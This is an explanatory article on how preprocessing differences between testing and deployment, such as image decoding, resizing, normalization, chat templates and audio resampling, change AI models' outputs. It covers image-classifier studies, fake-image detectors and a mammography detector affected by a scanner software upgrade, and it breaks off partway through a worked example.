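# How preprocessing differences between testing and deployment affect the safety of AI systems

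## What happens to an input before the model sees it

An AI model computes on numbers, so software first converts photos, recordings and typed messages into the numerical form the model needs. It may decode a file, change an image's size or a recording's sampling rate, rescale the values, or cut text into numbered pieces. Preprocessing is everything software does to an input between its arrival and the model receiving it. A pipeline is the full chain of preprocessing, model and postprocessing that turns an input into an output or an action.

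Safety tests evaluate a model together with particular preprocessing. This is true whether a developer is measuring how often a chat model complies with dangerous requests or how often a detector misses a tumor. If the live service prepares its inputs differently, users get a combination of model and preprocessing that nobody tested. This may make no practical difference, but it sometimes causes the same model to give a different answer to the same input.

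### A photo, a recording and a message

Take a phone photo, 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, on its way to an image classifier. Software decodes the compressed file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. It then resizes the grid, often to 224 by 224. That leaves one pixel for roughly every 240 in the original, and the resizing algorithm determines how to blend them. Next the software divides each value by 255, which brings it between 0 and 1. Last comes input normalization, for which Hugging Face's *Image Processor* gives the formula: subtract a fixed mean, then divide by a fixed standard deviation. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts openly released models and maintains much of the software for running them.)

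An example from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, normalizes red values using a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229. A red value of 128 becomes 0.502 after division by 255 and 0.074 after normalization. Without the division, the same pixel reaches the model as 557. An error that large tends to show up quickly, but a different blending method in the resizing step is much easier to miss because the picture still looks right. PyTorch's maintainers write that there is no standard way to preprocess images, that the right way can differ even between two versions of one model's weights, and that the wrong one may produce "decreased accuracy or incorrect outputs".

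A recording starts as a list of air-pressure measurements. In an example from Hugging Face, the recording has 22,050 measurements per second, but Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, needs 16,000, so software resamples the recording by computing new measurements at the lower rate. For many models, software then converts the recording into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy each band of pitches has in each short slice of time. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) takes 128 bands and 25-millisecond slices that start every 10 milliseconds, so one second of sound becomes about 100 columns of 128 numbers.

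Resampling mistakes are easy to miss. Hugging Face's *Add audio processing components* recommends that anyone adding an audio model to the company's library test that a wrong sampling rate raises an error. But the check can only use the rate the programmer declares, which in the Whisper example is 16,000, typed in by hand. If the programmer leaves out the resampling line, the code still runs, but the model receives speech stretched by 38% and correspondingly lower in pitch.

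A chat message goes through two conversions. The first is the chat template, a fixed format that marks who said what. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows a short exchange before and after this step for Alibaba's Qwen-3 model. The template puts a start marker and the speaker's role before each message and an end marker after it. It then opens the assistant's next turn, in this example with an empty block reserved for reasoning. The model receives all these additions along with the text the user typed.

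In the second conversion, a program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the numbered units a language model reads. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* lists four steps: normalize the text, split it into word-like pieces, cut those into smaller pieces and look up their numbers, and add any special tokens. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the normalizing step may include Unicode normalization, which converts both to one form. Hugging Face's *Components* describes the normalizer as optional, so two tokenizers can turn the same visible word into different numbers.

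The two conversions can also duplicate special tokens. A template normally includes these tokens, such as the BOS token, which marks the beginning of a sequence, but some tokenizers add them again. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that the duplicates hurt performance. Users can't see the duplicates on their screens, and some inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate its outputs, add hidden tokens of their own.

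### Training code, evaluation code, serving code

Developers usually write these steps in at least three places: the training code, which prepares the examples the model learns from; the evaluation code, which prepares the test questions; and the serving code, which prepares what users send.

Some of the differences are deliberate. Training code for images often crops each picture at random to give the model more variety, which is unwanted in a live service. Similarly, for chat models, Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a training library that ships its own chat templates with "training patches". For evaluation, lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates* documents a popular test program that applies the template only if the tester adds a flag. A tester who forgets the flag sends a chat model plain text, which is not what its users send.

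Evaluation settings can also differ from live use after the input stage. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, used a standard configuration in which models always pick the most likely next token. It required locally run models to produce at least 50 tokens and switched off the provider's content filters for the two hosted models. These settings are sensible for comparing models, but few users ever encounter a service configured this way.

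Serving code has the most reasons to process inputs differently, and the obvious one is speed. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the inference engine that Alibaba runs for about 100 models. The paper explains that a model release typically includes weights, a configuration, a tokenizer and a reference implementation, but doesn't specify how to run them as an online service. In Alibaba's early system, Python code handled tokenization, scheduling and other tasks, and on some workloads it added 10 to 20 milliseconds to every model call. The engineers moved much of the serving work into C++, a faster language, and for a year they also translated each new model's logic into it, until that became too laborious. Each translation could introduce small differences. Alibaba compares outputs with the reference implementation before launch, but Guo and colleagues report that some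 correctness bugs appeared only under sustained traffic, on mixed hardware or at the scale of the whole fleet.

Hardware and library defaults can also make the same line of code do different arithmetic on a tester's laptop and on a server. Hugging Face's *Image processors* describes two implementations of the photo steps above. One can run on graphics processors and is up to 33 times faster. The other runs on ordinary processors and remains available for older models, for people who need exactly the original numbers. Unless the programmer chooses one, the library uses the fast version if the necessary package is installed and the old version otherwise. Matching settings by name does not always remove the differences. In the forum thread *What is ViTImageProcessor doing?* a user got different results from two libraries although both were set to "bilinear" resizing, and the reply confirmed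 that resizing algorithms do not correspond one to one across frameworks.

Audio preprocessing also varies between models. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) compared models that each came with their own loading code. One averaged the channels of a recording, another converted everything to 16-bit mono files, a third kept four channels separate, and a fourth behaved differently depending on the version of a software package. With a hosted model, the provider runs this step rather than the customer. Google's *Audio understanding* states that its Gemini service reduces the resolution of incoming audio, merges the channels into one and produces 32 tokens per second of audio.

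Another factor is the division of labor. Almeida, writing about experience at the bank Nubank, notes that the people who train a model usually don't put it into production, and that the two groups work in different environments. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021) collected cases in which people building such systems had wrong or incomplete assumptions about each other's parts. Missing details of how a team had derived the training data from raw data accounted for 62% of the mismatches about training data, and missing details of the deployed model's data pipeline accounted for 21% of those about live data. One interviewee said that at deployment, "you don't have the data coming through that same route anymore." These figures measure how often practitioners lacked the information, not how often a model then behaved differently.

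### Training-serving skew

Google's engineers called this problem "training-serving skew" long before chat models. TensorFlow's *Towards ML Engineering* (2020), a history of the company's machine-learning platforms, lists "Training-Serving Skew Detection" among the tools of Sibyl, an internal system that Google used for about 14 years and has since retired. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers that was also the subject of an invited talk in 2016, defines the skew as a difference between performance in training and performance in serving. According to the guide, this can happen because the two pipelines handle data differently, the data change over time, or the model's output feeds back into what it later learns from. To test for the first cause, engineers can check whether the model gives exactly the same result for the same example in training and in serving. If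 it does not, the likely explanation is an engineering error.

The best-documented early case comes from the Google Play app store. Baylor, Breck and colleagues (2017), in *TFX*, describe the system that ranked apps for visitors to the store's homepage. Its inputs were features, meaning recorded properties of the user, the context and each app. When the Play team compared the training data with the logs of the live system for the same day, a few features turned out to be always present in training and always missing from the logs. The team removed the discrepancy and ran an online A/B experiment, in which some visitors get the old version and some the new. The install rate on the store's main landing page rose by 2%. (Zinkevich also mentions a 2% gain in Play's install rate, but that one came from refreshing a table that had been out of date for six months.)

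An experiment on live traffic is good evidence that the skew was reducing installs. The fault had persisted even in a store with more than a billion active users, where people watch such numbers closely. But the experiment measured a commercial outcome, and missing inputs are a cruder fault than a photo resized by a slightly different method. The Play case is therefore a reason to look for skew, and only weak evidence of how much harm to expect from it.

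The term "training-serving skew" has since been used in several ways. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) applies it to a model that serves people unlike those in its training data, which is closer to the second of Zinkevich's causes. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) keeps to the software and notes that production code can differ from the code for training "or testing". In the narrow sense, training-serving skew is a difference between how training code and live code prepare inputs. The mention of testing matters for safety because the same kind of difference can arise between evaluation code and live code.

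The standard remedy is to write the preprocessing steps once and reuse them. Baylor and colleagues built their platform to export the data transformations as part of the trained model, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) still recommends shared transformation code. This works best where one organization controls both ends, as Google did with Play. It is harder when one company releases a model, a second tests it and a third serves it. Even within one organization, full consistency may not be achievable. *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a review of research and practice, found both advice to keep the two pipelines consistent and arguments for letting them differ, because live data must be processed quickly.

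### What a safety test measures

Unsafe outcomes can take different forms in different systems. A detector that matters for safety, such as one for tumors or faked voices, can miss its target or raise a false alarm. Such detectors act when a score passes a decision threshold, so a small shift in the score can sometimes cause either error. A chat model can comply with a harmful request, and its attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests it complies with. An agent, a model that operates software by itself, can take a wrong action, such as pressing "Delete" when the task called for "Cancel". A photo app that starts to confuse two dog breeds after an update has become worse, but its errors are not safety failures in this sense.

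Now call the model f, the preprocessing in the evaluation p, and the preprocessing in the live service q. For an input x, the test examines f(p(x)), while the user meets f(q(x)). The test estimates the risk under p:

R(p) = the share of inputs x for which f(p(x)) leads to an unsafe outcome.

The number that matters to users is R(q), the same share for f(q(x)). A safety result carries over to the extent that R(p) predicts R(q). Two pipelines can have the same average but give different results on individual inputs, so comparing averages is not quite enough. The disagreement rate is the share of identical inputs on which their results differ.

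Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 requests through both pipelines. Each pipeline produces 20 unsafe answers, but only 10 of the requests get an unsafe answer from both.

| | Unsafe with q | Safe with q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe with p** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Safe with p** | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Both pipelines score 2%, but 20 requests changed outcome, 10 in each direction, so the disagreement rate is also 2%. In general, if b of n requests are unsafe only with p and c are unsafe only with q, then R(q) − R(p) = (c − b)/n, and the disagreement rate is (b + c)/n. The scores can never differ by more than the disagreement rate, but pipelines with equal scores can still disagree. When both score 2%, the disagreement rate can be anything from zero, if the same 20 requests fail in both, to 4%, if no request fails in both.

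The test gives the right number to someone who only needs the overall failure rate for requests like those in the test, because the rate in live use is also 2%. But a filter built to block exactly the 20 requests that failed in the test would miss half of the live failures, because the test recorded those requests as safe. The change in which requests fail also matters if the 10 new failures are more serious than the 10 that disappeared, or if they mostly affect one group of users.

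### Other reasons for a different answer

Several things besides preprocessing can change a model's answers, and they need different remedies. For example, if a chat service becomes popular in a new country, the mix of inputs changes even though the preprocessing stays the same. The remedy is to test with more representative requests.

Random variation can change f(p(x)) even when the pipeline stays the same, because many chat models pick each token partly by chance. Zinkevich recommends measuring how much a new system's results differ from the current one's before any user sees them, and checking that a system compared with itself shows a difference close to zero. If two runs of the same pipeline differ on 1.5% of requests, a 2% rate between two different pipelines is weak evidence that preprocessing matters.

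Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, changes f slightly but leaves p unchanged. The same is true of numerical differences inside the model. Computers round, so doing the same sums in a different order can change the last digits, which occasionally changes which token the model chooses and with it the rest of the answer. Verma (2026) reports in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that switching only the attention backend (the code for the step in which a model relates tokens to one another) changed the generated text on 39 to 55% of prompts. Verma distinguishes changed text from a changed task result. This distinction also applies to safety, since two refusals in different words are the same outcome. A disagreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts differences in wording or differences between safe and unsafe responses.

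In principle, it is easy to distinguish preprocessing from other causes by saving the numbers that reach the model and comparing p(x) with q(x). If they are identical, the cause lies elsewhere. In practice, a move to a new serving stack (the software and hardware that run a model for its users) may change the template, the precision and the arithmetic at once, and customers of a hosted model usually cannot inspect q(x).

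## Image classifiers moved to other software and other devices

Researchers can keep the weights of an openly released image classifier fixed, replace one preprocessing step at a time and see which answers change, which customers of a hosted model usually cannot do. Most of these experiments use photos of everyday objects, so they measure how much a classifier's behavior can change rather than how much harm results. A few recent ones involve fake-image detectors and medical scans, where a wrong answer matters more.

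### One file, different pixels

A JPEG file does not contain pixel values. The format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, ranging from completely flat to finely checkered. To recover the pixels, a decoder adds the patterns back together using the inverse cosine transform. For the pixel at position (m, n) in a block, the formula is:

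f(m, n) = Σₖ Σₗ α(k) α(l) F(k, l) cos[(2m + 1)kπ/16] cos[(2n + 1)lπ/16]

F(k, l) is the stored strength of one pattern, where k and l run from 0 to 7. The scaling factor α is √(1/8) when the index is 0, and 1/2 otherwise.

The inverse discrete cosine transform used in JPEG decoding has one exact answer, but the full sum is slow to compute, so many decoders use faster approximations. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) notes that the JPEG standard does not require decoders to agree bit for bit. TensorFlow, for example, used either a fast or an accurate version of the transform by default, depending on the system.

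The decoder also has to convert colors, because JPEG stores a brightness value, Y, and two color values instead of red, green and blue. To get red, the Python library Pillow computes Y + 1.402 × (Cr − 128), where Cr is one of the color values. OpenCV, another popular library, uses 1.403. If Y is 100 and Cr is 174, Pillow's formula gives 164.492 and OpenCV's gives 164.538. These round to 164 and 165, so the model receives a different number, though nobody would see the difference in the image.

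Some chips convert colors a second time. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of differences between training and deployment systems, describes decoding hardware that outputs a video format called NV12. This format stores less color detail than brightness detail, which reduces the average from the usual 24 bits per pixel to 12. To convert the image back to red, green and blue, software then has to fill in the missing color detail and round the results.

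Speed is still a good reason to replace a decoder. *Accelerating Data Preprocessing for Efficient Vision Model Inference on Jetson Edge Device* (2026) found that preprocessing took up to 64% of the total time when ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, processed a large photo collection. Decoding accounted for 53 to 87% of the preprocessing time, depending on image size.

Decoders can also differ in which files they accept. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) excluded 276 WhatsApp images from one of its speed tests because not every decoder accepted them. For a safety filter, a rejected file matters more than a slight color difference, because the model never scores the image and some other rule has to determine whether it gets through.

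### Resizing and rescaling

Resizing can change the pixels much more than decoding does. When a row of four pixels with the values 0, 255, 0, 255 is shrunk to two, keeping the first pixel of each pair gives 0, 0, which is black. Averaging each pair gives 127.5, 127.5, a medium gray. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, the first method gives white, while averaging gives the same gray.

Real resizing software does something similar in two dimensions. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) describes how it finds where each new pixel falls on the old grid, then takes a weighted sum of the old pixels around that point. The methods differ in how many pixels they use and how they weight them. Nearest-neighbor resizing copies one pixel, bilinear combines four, and bicubic combines 16.

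These numbers are small compared with how much a photo usually shrinks. In the earlier phone-photo example, each new pixel replaces about 240 old ones. Plain bilinear resizing uses only four of them, so fine patterns can disappear or turn into false ones. Anti-aliasing prevents most of this by computing each new pixel from a wider area of the original.

Whether a function called "bilinear" includes anti-aliasing depends on the library and its settings. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image libraries, used bilinear resizing without anti-aliasing in some of its tests, which required explicitly turning anti-aliasing off in TorchVision and DALI. Even with it off, the libraries could differ in how they chose crops and rounded coordinates.

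The number of resizing steps matters too. Shocher shows that with the usual methods, halving an image twice generally gives a different result from shrinking it to a quarter of its size at once. A service that stores a reduced copy of each upload and later shrinks that copy for the model may therefore give the model different pixels than a test that shrinks the original directly. Shocher reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 pixels to 255 in one to five steps, and found that classifiers' top answers changed with the number of steps. The experiment did not measure whether the answers became less accurate.

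Normalization follows resizing, and a wrong setting there affects every pixel. Some models expect values from −1 to 1 and others expect 0 to 1. A mid-gray pixel of 128 becomes 128/127.5 − 1, or about 0.004, on the first scale and 128/255, or about 0.502, on the second. If a model that expects the first scale receives the second, the effect is the same as giving it a washed-out photo. The mid-gray pixel's value of 0.502 represents light gray on the model's scale. Black becomes 0, which represents mid-gray, and only white keeps its correct value.

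The order of the colors can also be wrong. OpenCV decodes images as blue, green, red, whereas TensorFlow and PyTorch use red, green, blue. If a programmer passes an OpenCV image to a TensorFlow or PyTorch model without swapping the channels, orange objects appear blue in the model's input. None of these mistakes stops the program, because the model still gets a grid of numbers of the right size. Li, Dakkak and colleagues call them "silent errors".

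### How much accuracy the differences cost

*SysNoise* reports the broadest measurements, covering more than 20 vision models. The researchers trained the classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, using NVIDIA's DALI library to prepare the images. They then tested the same weights with four decoders (Pillow, OpenCV, FFmpeg and DALI), 11 resizing methods from Pillow and OpenCV, and a conversion to a video color format and back.

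ResNet-50 started at 76.39% accuracy. Changing the decoder lowered its accuracy by an average of 0.98 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for changing the resizing method and 0.09 for the color conversion. The worst resizing method lowered accuracy by 1.69 points. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave almost identical accuracy, so these losses are not random variation.

All the differences combined lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.95 points, making it less accurate than ResNet-34, a smaller model from the same family. Differences in resizing alone lowered the accuracy of MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, by 4.02 points on average and by 9.31 points with the worst method.

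However, the combined figures include more than preprocessing. *SysNoise* also changed the numerical precision, how some layers round the size of their output, and how some models enlarge their internal maps of the image. For detectors, which draw boxes around objects, it also changed a detail of how software calculates the boxes after the model runs. The table below separates these causes by adding up the worst loss from each individual change. The classifiers' scores are percentages of correct answers. The detector's score is mAP (mean average precision), which measures how well it finds the right objects and how accurately it places the boxes. The segmentation model's score measures how well the regions it outlines match the true ones.

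| Model | Task | Preprocessing | Inside the model | After the model | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | Classification | 9.93 | 0.04 | – | 9.97 |
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 2.76 | 1.30 | – | 3.95 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | Detection | 3.27 | 4.90 | 2.39 | 10.67 |
| DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 | Segmentation | 0.06 | 7.09 | – | 4.51 |

The split is approximate because the effects are not additive, as the last row shows. Preprocessing explains nearly all of MCUNet's loss and about two thirds of ResNet-50's. For the Faster R-CNN detector, it explains roughly 30%, and most of the 10.67-point drop comes from changes inside or after the model. Changing the decoder had almost no effect on detection. The detector's loss is therefore not good evidence of what a different image library does.

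The maximum classification losses reflect a bad choice of resizing method rather than a typical one, because the 11 methods include crude ones such as nearest neighbor. However, the benchmark reports changes in accuracy rather than disagreement rates, so it may understate how many individual answers changed.

### Wrong settings on phones

*SysNoise* mostly compared reasonable choices, while *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) looked at outright mistakes. The researchers collected common errors from engineers who ship machine-learning products for phones and other devices, then introduced them one at a time into apps on Google's Pixel phones. They compared the results with those of the same model on the phone with its original preprocessing.

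For image classifiers, a different resizing method changed accuracy by 1 to 3%, similar to the losses in *SysNoise*. The wrong color order lowered accuracy by 7 to 19%, and the wrong normalization scale lowered it by up to 20%. The worst error was rotating the image by 90 degrees, which can happen when an app ignores how the user is holding the phone. It lowered accuracy by 21 to 39%, even though most of these models had been trained on altered copies of images, such as rotated and flipped ones.

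The same errors affected object detectors less. Wrong colors or normalization lowered their scores by up to 4%, and a different resizing method lowered them by only 0.1%. Qiu and colleagues also tested two models that recognize short spoken commands. These models take spectrograms as input, and using the wrong numerical scale for the spectrograms significantly reduced accuracy. Changes to text input did not always affect accuracy. Converting movie reviews to lower case drastically changed the numbers inside one model but left its accuracy exactly the same.

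The researchers planted these errors, so the percentages do not measure how often such errors occur in real apps. The paper does describe a large internet search company whose image models performed much worse after deployment, and it reports that such problems can take weeks or months to debug. An error that reduces accuracy by 20% should show up in any test of the finished app. It is most dangerous when a developer tests the model on a workstation and assumes it will behave the same way on the phone.

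### Five phones photographing the same screen

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) measured how often a model's answer changes with the phone that took the photo, in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. They placed five phones in front of a computer screen in a dark room and had them photograph the same pictures of bottles, bags and backpacks. They gave all the photos to one copy of MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones. Accuracy was similar for all five phones, between 59 and 64%. But for 14 to 17% of the pictures, the model classified at least one phone's photo correctly and at least one other's incorrectly.

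This measure is not quite the same as the disagreement rate between two pipelines, because five phones give more chances for one to differ and cases in which every answer is wrong are ignored. The phones also have different lenses and sensors, which are not part of preprocessing. Even photos from one phone can get different answers. In two shots taken a second apart, without anyone touching the phone, the model identified the same object first as a "bubble" and then as a "water bottle". Such changes were much less common within one phone model than between different phone models.

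To separate the causes, the researchers started from raw photos and changed one step at a time:

| What changed | Accuracy | Pictures with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% |
| Software that develops the raw photo | 49.96% or 54.75% | 14.11% |

In the first row, accuracy differed by only half a point between the three quality settings, but for 7.6% of the pictures, whether the answer was correct depended on the setting.

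The last row compares two programs, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick, as stand-ins for the image-processing chips in phones. The two accuracies and the 14.11% figure imply that about 9.5% of the pictures were classified correctly only with ImageMagick. Photoshop had the lower overall accuracy, but about 4.7% of the pictures were still classified correctly only with it.

In another test, Cidon and colleagues removed the cameras from the comparison by putting identical image files on five phones. The share of unstable answers fell to 0.64%. Two of the phones decoded JPEGs differently from the other three, and the differences disappeared when the researchers used PNG files, which are lossless. This is the cleanest measurement of a decoder's effect alone, and it is less than a twentieth of the headline figure. Most of the disagreement between phones came from how they develop and compress photos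 before an app opens the file.

The size of these effects also depends on the model. MobileNetV2 was wrong on more than a third of the photos, and it had low confidence on most of the unstable ones, so a tiny difference was enough to change its answer. A better classifier would probably have fewer borderline cases. But on a noticeable number of photos, the model was very confident with one phone and not with another. These photos are a particular concern for a system with a decision threshold, because moving the threshold slightly would not catch them.

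### Do larger models still notice?

*SysNoise* found that larger models were less affected by such details than smaller ones in the same family, but still had losses. In the ResNet family, the average loss from a change of decoder fell from 1.98 points for the smallest model to 0.68 for the largest, and the loss from resizing fell from 2.11 to 0.62. In the EfficientNet family, the combined loss fell from 4.39 to 2.32.

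But the trend does not hold for every kind of difference. Vision transformers, a newer design, were more sensitive to the color conversion than the other models, and in one family the loss rose from 0.46 points for the smallest model to 0.93 for the largest. ResNet-101 lost more than ResNet-50 when the researchers combined all the changes. Even the largest models in the benchmark are tiny compared with today's, so the results provide little evidence about the chat models that now interpret images, which also have their own resizing limits.

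More recent work suggests that large-scale training does not entirely remove this sensitivity. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) examined models such as CLIP, which learn from large numbers of captioned images and turn each picture into a list of numbers that other systems can use. These numbers retain traces of JPEG compression and of the resizing method. In some experiments, the researchers applied the same processing either to images of the same kind of object or to images of different kinds, and found that the traces could help or hurt object recognition. These arrangements are artificial, so the experiments show that the traces can matter, but not how often they do.

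Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, tested the cruder mistakes, including wrong color order, inverted brightness and rotation by 90 degrees, on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They kept a fault in the main comparison only if it usually removed at least a tenth of the model's accuracy, and all three did so on both models. This agrees with the earlier phone experiments on color order and rotation, and extends those findings to the vision transformer, a newer design. Neither of these newer studies repeats the *SysNoise* comparison of decoders and resizing methods on current models, so that paper's figures for small differences cover only the models of its time.

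### Fake-image detectors and an ultrasound probe

Errors matter more in software that detects fake photos. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors on real photos and on images from several AI generators. It measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random real photo. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On images from a generator called BigGAN, one detector's AUROC was 0.911 when the software first resized all images to 512 pixels, but 0.528 when it left them at their original size.

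The average could hide the problem here too. Another version of the detector scored 0.740 overall with resizing and 0.735 without, but its score on BigGAN images alone fell from 0.812 to 0.605. The ranking of generators by how easy their images were to detect also changed with the preprocessing. Each generator contributed only 100 fakes, so small differences could be due to chance, but a drop from 0.911 to 0.528 is too large for that.

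Routine processing before an image reaches the detector can have a similar effect. *Déjà VAE* (2026) examined a test collection in which real and fake images differed in size, so a detector could use size as a clue. When the researchers resized the fakes to remove this clue, every detector caught fewer of them. In a control, they resized and re-saved the fakes without matching their shapes to those of the real photos, and this alone caused most of each detector's drop. Since websites often resize and compress uploads, a detector that does well on original files may miss many of the same fakes after someone posts them.

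*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) moved a model that measures unborn babies' heads from hospital scanners to a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. Stretching the probe's images to the model's input size gave an average error of 49.45 millimeters. Letterboxing, which adds blank borders so that the picture keeps its shape, reduced the error to 16.59 millimeters. With stretching, the model underestimated the head's size in every case, because squeezing the picture in one direction makes the head look smaller.

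A fetal head measurement that is off by 5 centimeters would be clinically useless, and possibly harmful if someone relied on it. But fixing the preprocessing did not make the model safe to use with the probe. Even the best version, with an error of 16.12 millimeters, left a 6.9-fold gap between the devices, so the resizing mistake was only part of the problem.

### What helps

The most direct remedy is to train the model with the range of preprocessing methods used in deployment. *SysNoise* tested this with "mix training", in which the software picks a decoder or resizing method at random throughout training. A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow's bilinear method reached 76.57% accuracy with that method, but 75.35% with OpenCV's bilinear method and 72.09% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbor method. After mix training, accuracy stayed between 75.79% and 76.44% across all six methods tested, though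 accuracy with Pillow's bilinear method fell by about 0.4 percentage points.

Mixing decoders worked even better, with accuracy between 76.41 and 76.53% for all three decoders tested. But the model was trained with these same decoders and resizing methods, so the experiment does not show how accurate it would be with an unfamiliar one. Training with only OpenCV's bilinear method was simpler and almost as accurate as mixing resizing methods, averaging 75.99% across the six methods compared with 76.16%.

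Cidon and colleagues used a related method for phones. During training, the model receives two versions of each picture, x and x′, and minimizes

L = L₀(x) + α Lₛ(x, x′)

where L₀ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, Lₛ is a penalty for treating the two versions differently, and α determines how much the second penalty counts. Ordinary additional training on Samsung photos left 7.22% of pictures with unstable answers between the Samsung phone and an iPhone. Adding the second penalty, with matching iPhone photos as x′, reduced this to 3.91%. Just ten iPhone photos per category achieved 4.22%. With artificial changes in color, brightness and compression instead of iPhone photos, a variant of the method achieved 4.52%, which is useful for developers who cannot buy every phone on the market.

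Some popular methods for making models more robust helped little or made things worse. In *SysNoise*, adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand tiny changes chosen to fool it, increased the accuracy losses for most types of difference, including decoding and resizing. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave more consistent results across systems, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 19.2%. Standard data augmentation, which alters training images, helped with decoders but not with resizing.

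Test-time adaptation did worse still. *SysNoise* tested a version called TENT, which adjusts a model during use to make its answers more confident. With TENT, ResNet-50's average loss from a different decoder rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points, and its loss from resizing from 0.75 to 4.67. *SysNoise* suggests that the original differences were so small that the adjustment did more harm than good. TENT helped only with color conversion on vision transformers, and only slightly.

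Li, Cai and colleagues found that the same approach recovers little even when the fault is large. When the color channels were in the wrong order, it restored 18% of the accuracy that ResNet-50 had lost and 3% of what the vision transformer had lost. Further training on 500 labeled images also restored 18% for ResNet-50 but made the transformer worse. A simple script that tried different color orders recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on both models. An AI agent that could edit the weights did equally well, and it also repaired the inverted and rotated inputs, which the script could not. The general methods adapt the model as if swapped color channels were a new kind of photo, but the swap is a specific mistake that can be corrected exactly.

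Developers can find such mistakes more easily by comparing the preprocessing directly than by watching accuracy. Qiu and colleagues' tool records what happens at each step on the phone, runs the same inputs through a reference pipeline and reports where the numbers first diverge. Using it takes fewer than 15 lines of code. Some image models, such as those from Google's platform, include their preprocessing steps. That would prevent a wrong normalization scale, but it cannot undo changes the phone's camera software has already made to the photo. When Cidon and colleagues replaced the phones' processing with one consistent conversion of raw photos, unstable answers became only 11.5% less common.

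## Breast screening after a scanner software upgrade

A mammography scanner's software processes each image before anyone sees it, reducing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting contrast to suit a human viewer. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues explain in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) that AI companies design their products for these processed images, largely because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed ones. The scanner's manufacturer therefore controls part of the AI's preprocessing and can change it with a software upgrade. In 2023, researchers in Aberdeen, Scotland, reported how several such upgrades affected the results of a commercial cancer detector.

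### The same detector before and after

The UK's screening program invites women aged about 50 to 70 for X-rays every three years and takes two views of each breast. Two specialists read the images, and a third settles disagreements. If the images look suspicious, the center recalls the woman for further tests.

The Aberdeen researchers had the company Kheiron run its detector, Mia, on the images from 55,916 past screenings. Mia scores each woman from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.1117 counted as a recommendation to recall her. Kheiron had set this threshold beforehand and ran the detector without access to the diagnoses. The screenings dated from 2016 to 2019, so the AI did not affect anyone's care.

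All the images came from five scanners of one model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several other scanners, including an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on this one. At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the center recalled 5.0%. It flagged 438 of the 450 cancers that routine screening had found, with about 60 false alarms for each cancer flagged.

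Kheiron then used part of the data to set a new threshold of 0.2938, which revealed a second problem. Mia did not change during the study, but on four of the scanners the share of women it would recall jumped, on a different date for each scanner. The researchers checked the technical records stored with the images and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the scanner software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth scanner, in a mobile unit, kept the old version.

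| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly recall rate, Mia | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| Monthly recall rate, first human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| Cancers flagged by first human reader | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared by first human reader | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The staggered dates make it unlikely that a change in the women attending caused the jumps, since such a change would not follow each scanner's upgrade schedule. The human results also support this, since the first reader saw the same upgraded images and did no worse.

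### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Despite the false alarms, Mia was good at telling suspicious images from normal ones. Its AUC, the same measure as the fake-image detectors' AUROC, was 0.95, so a randomly chosen woman with cancer had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen woman without it. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when many healthy women score above the recall threshold.

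Five invented women show how the two can come apart. Only woman E has cancer, and the upgrade adds 0.16 to every score.

| Woman | Score before upgrade | Score after upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| E (cancer) | 0.60 | 0.76 |

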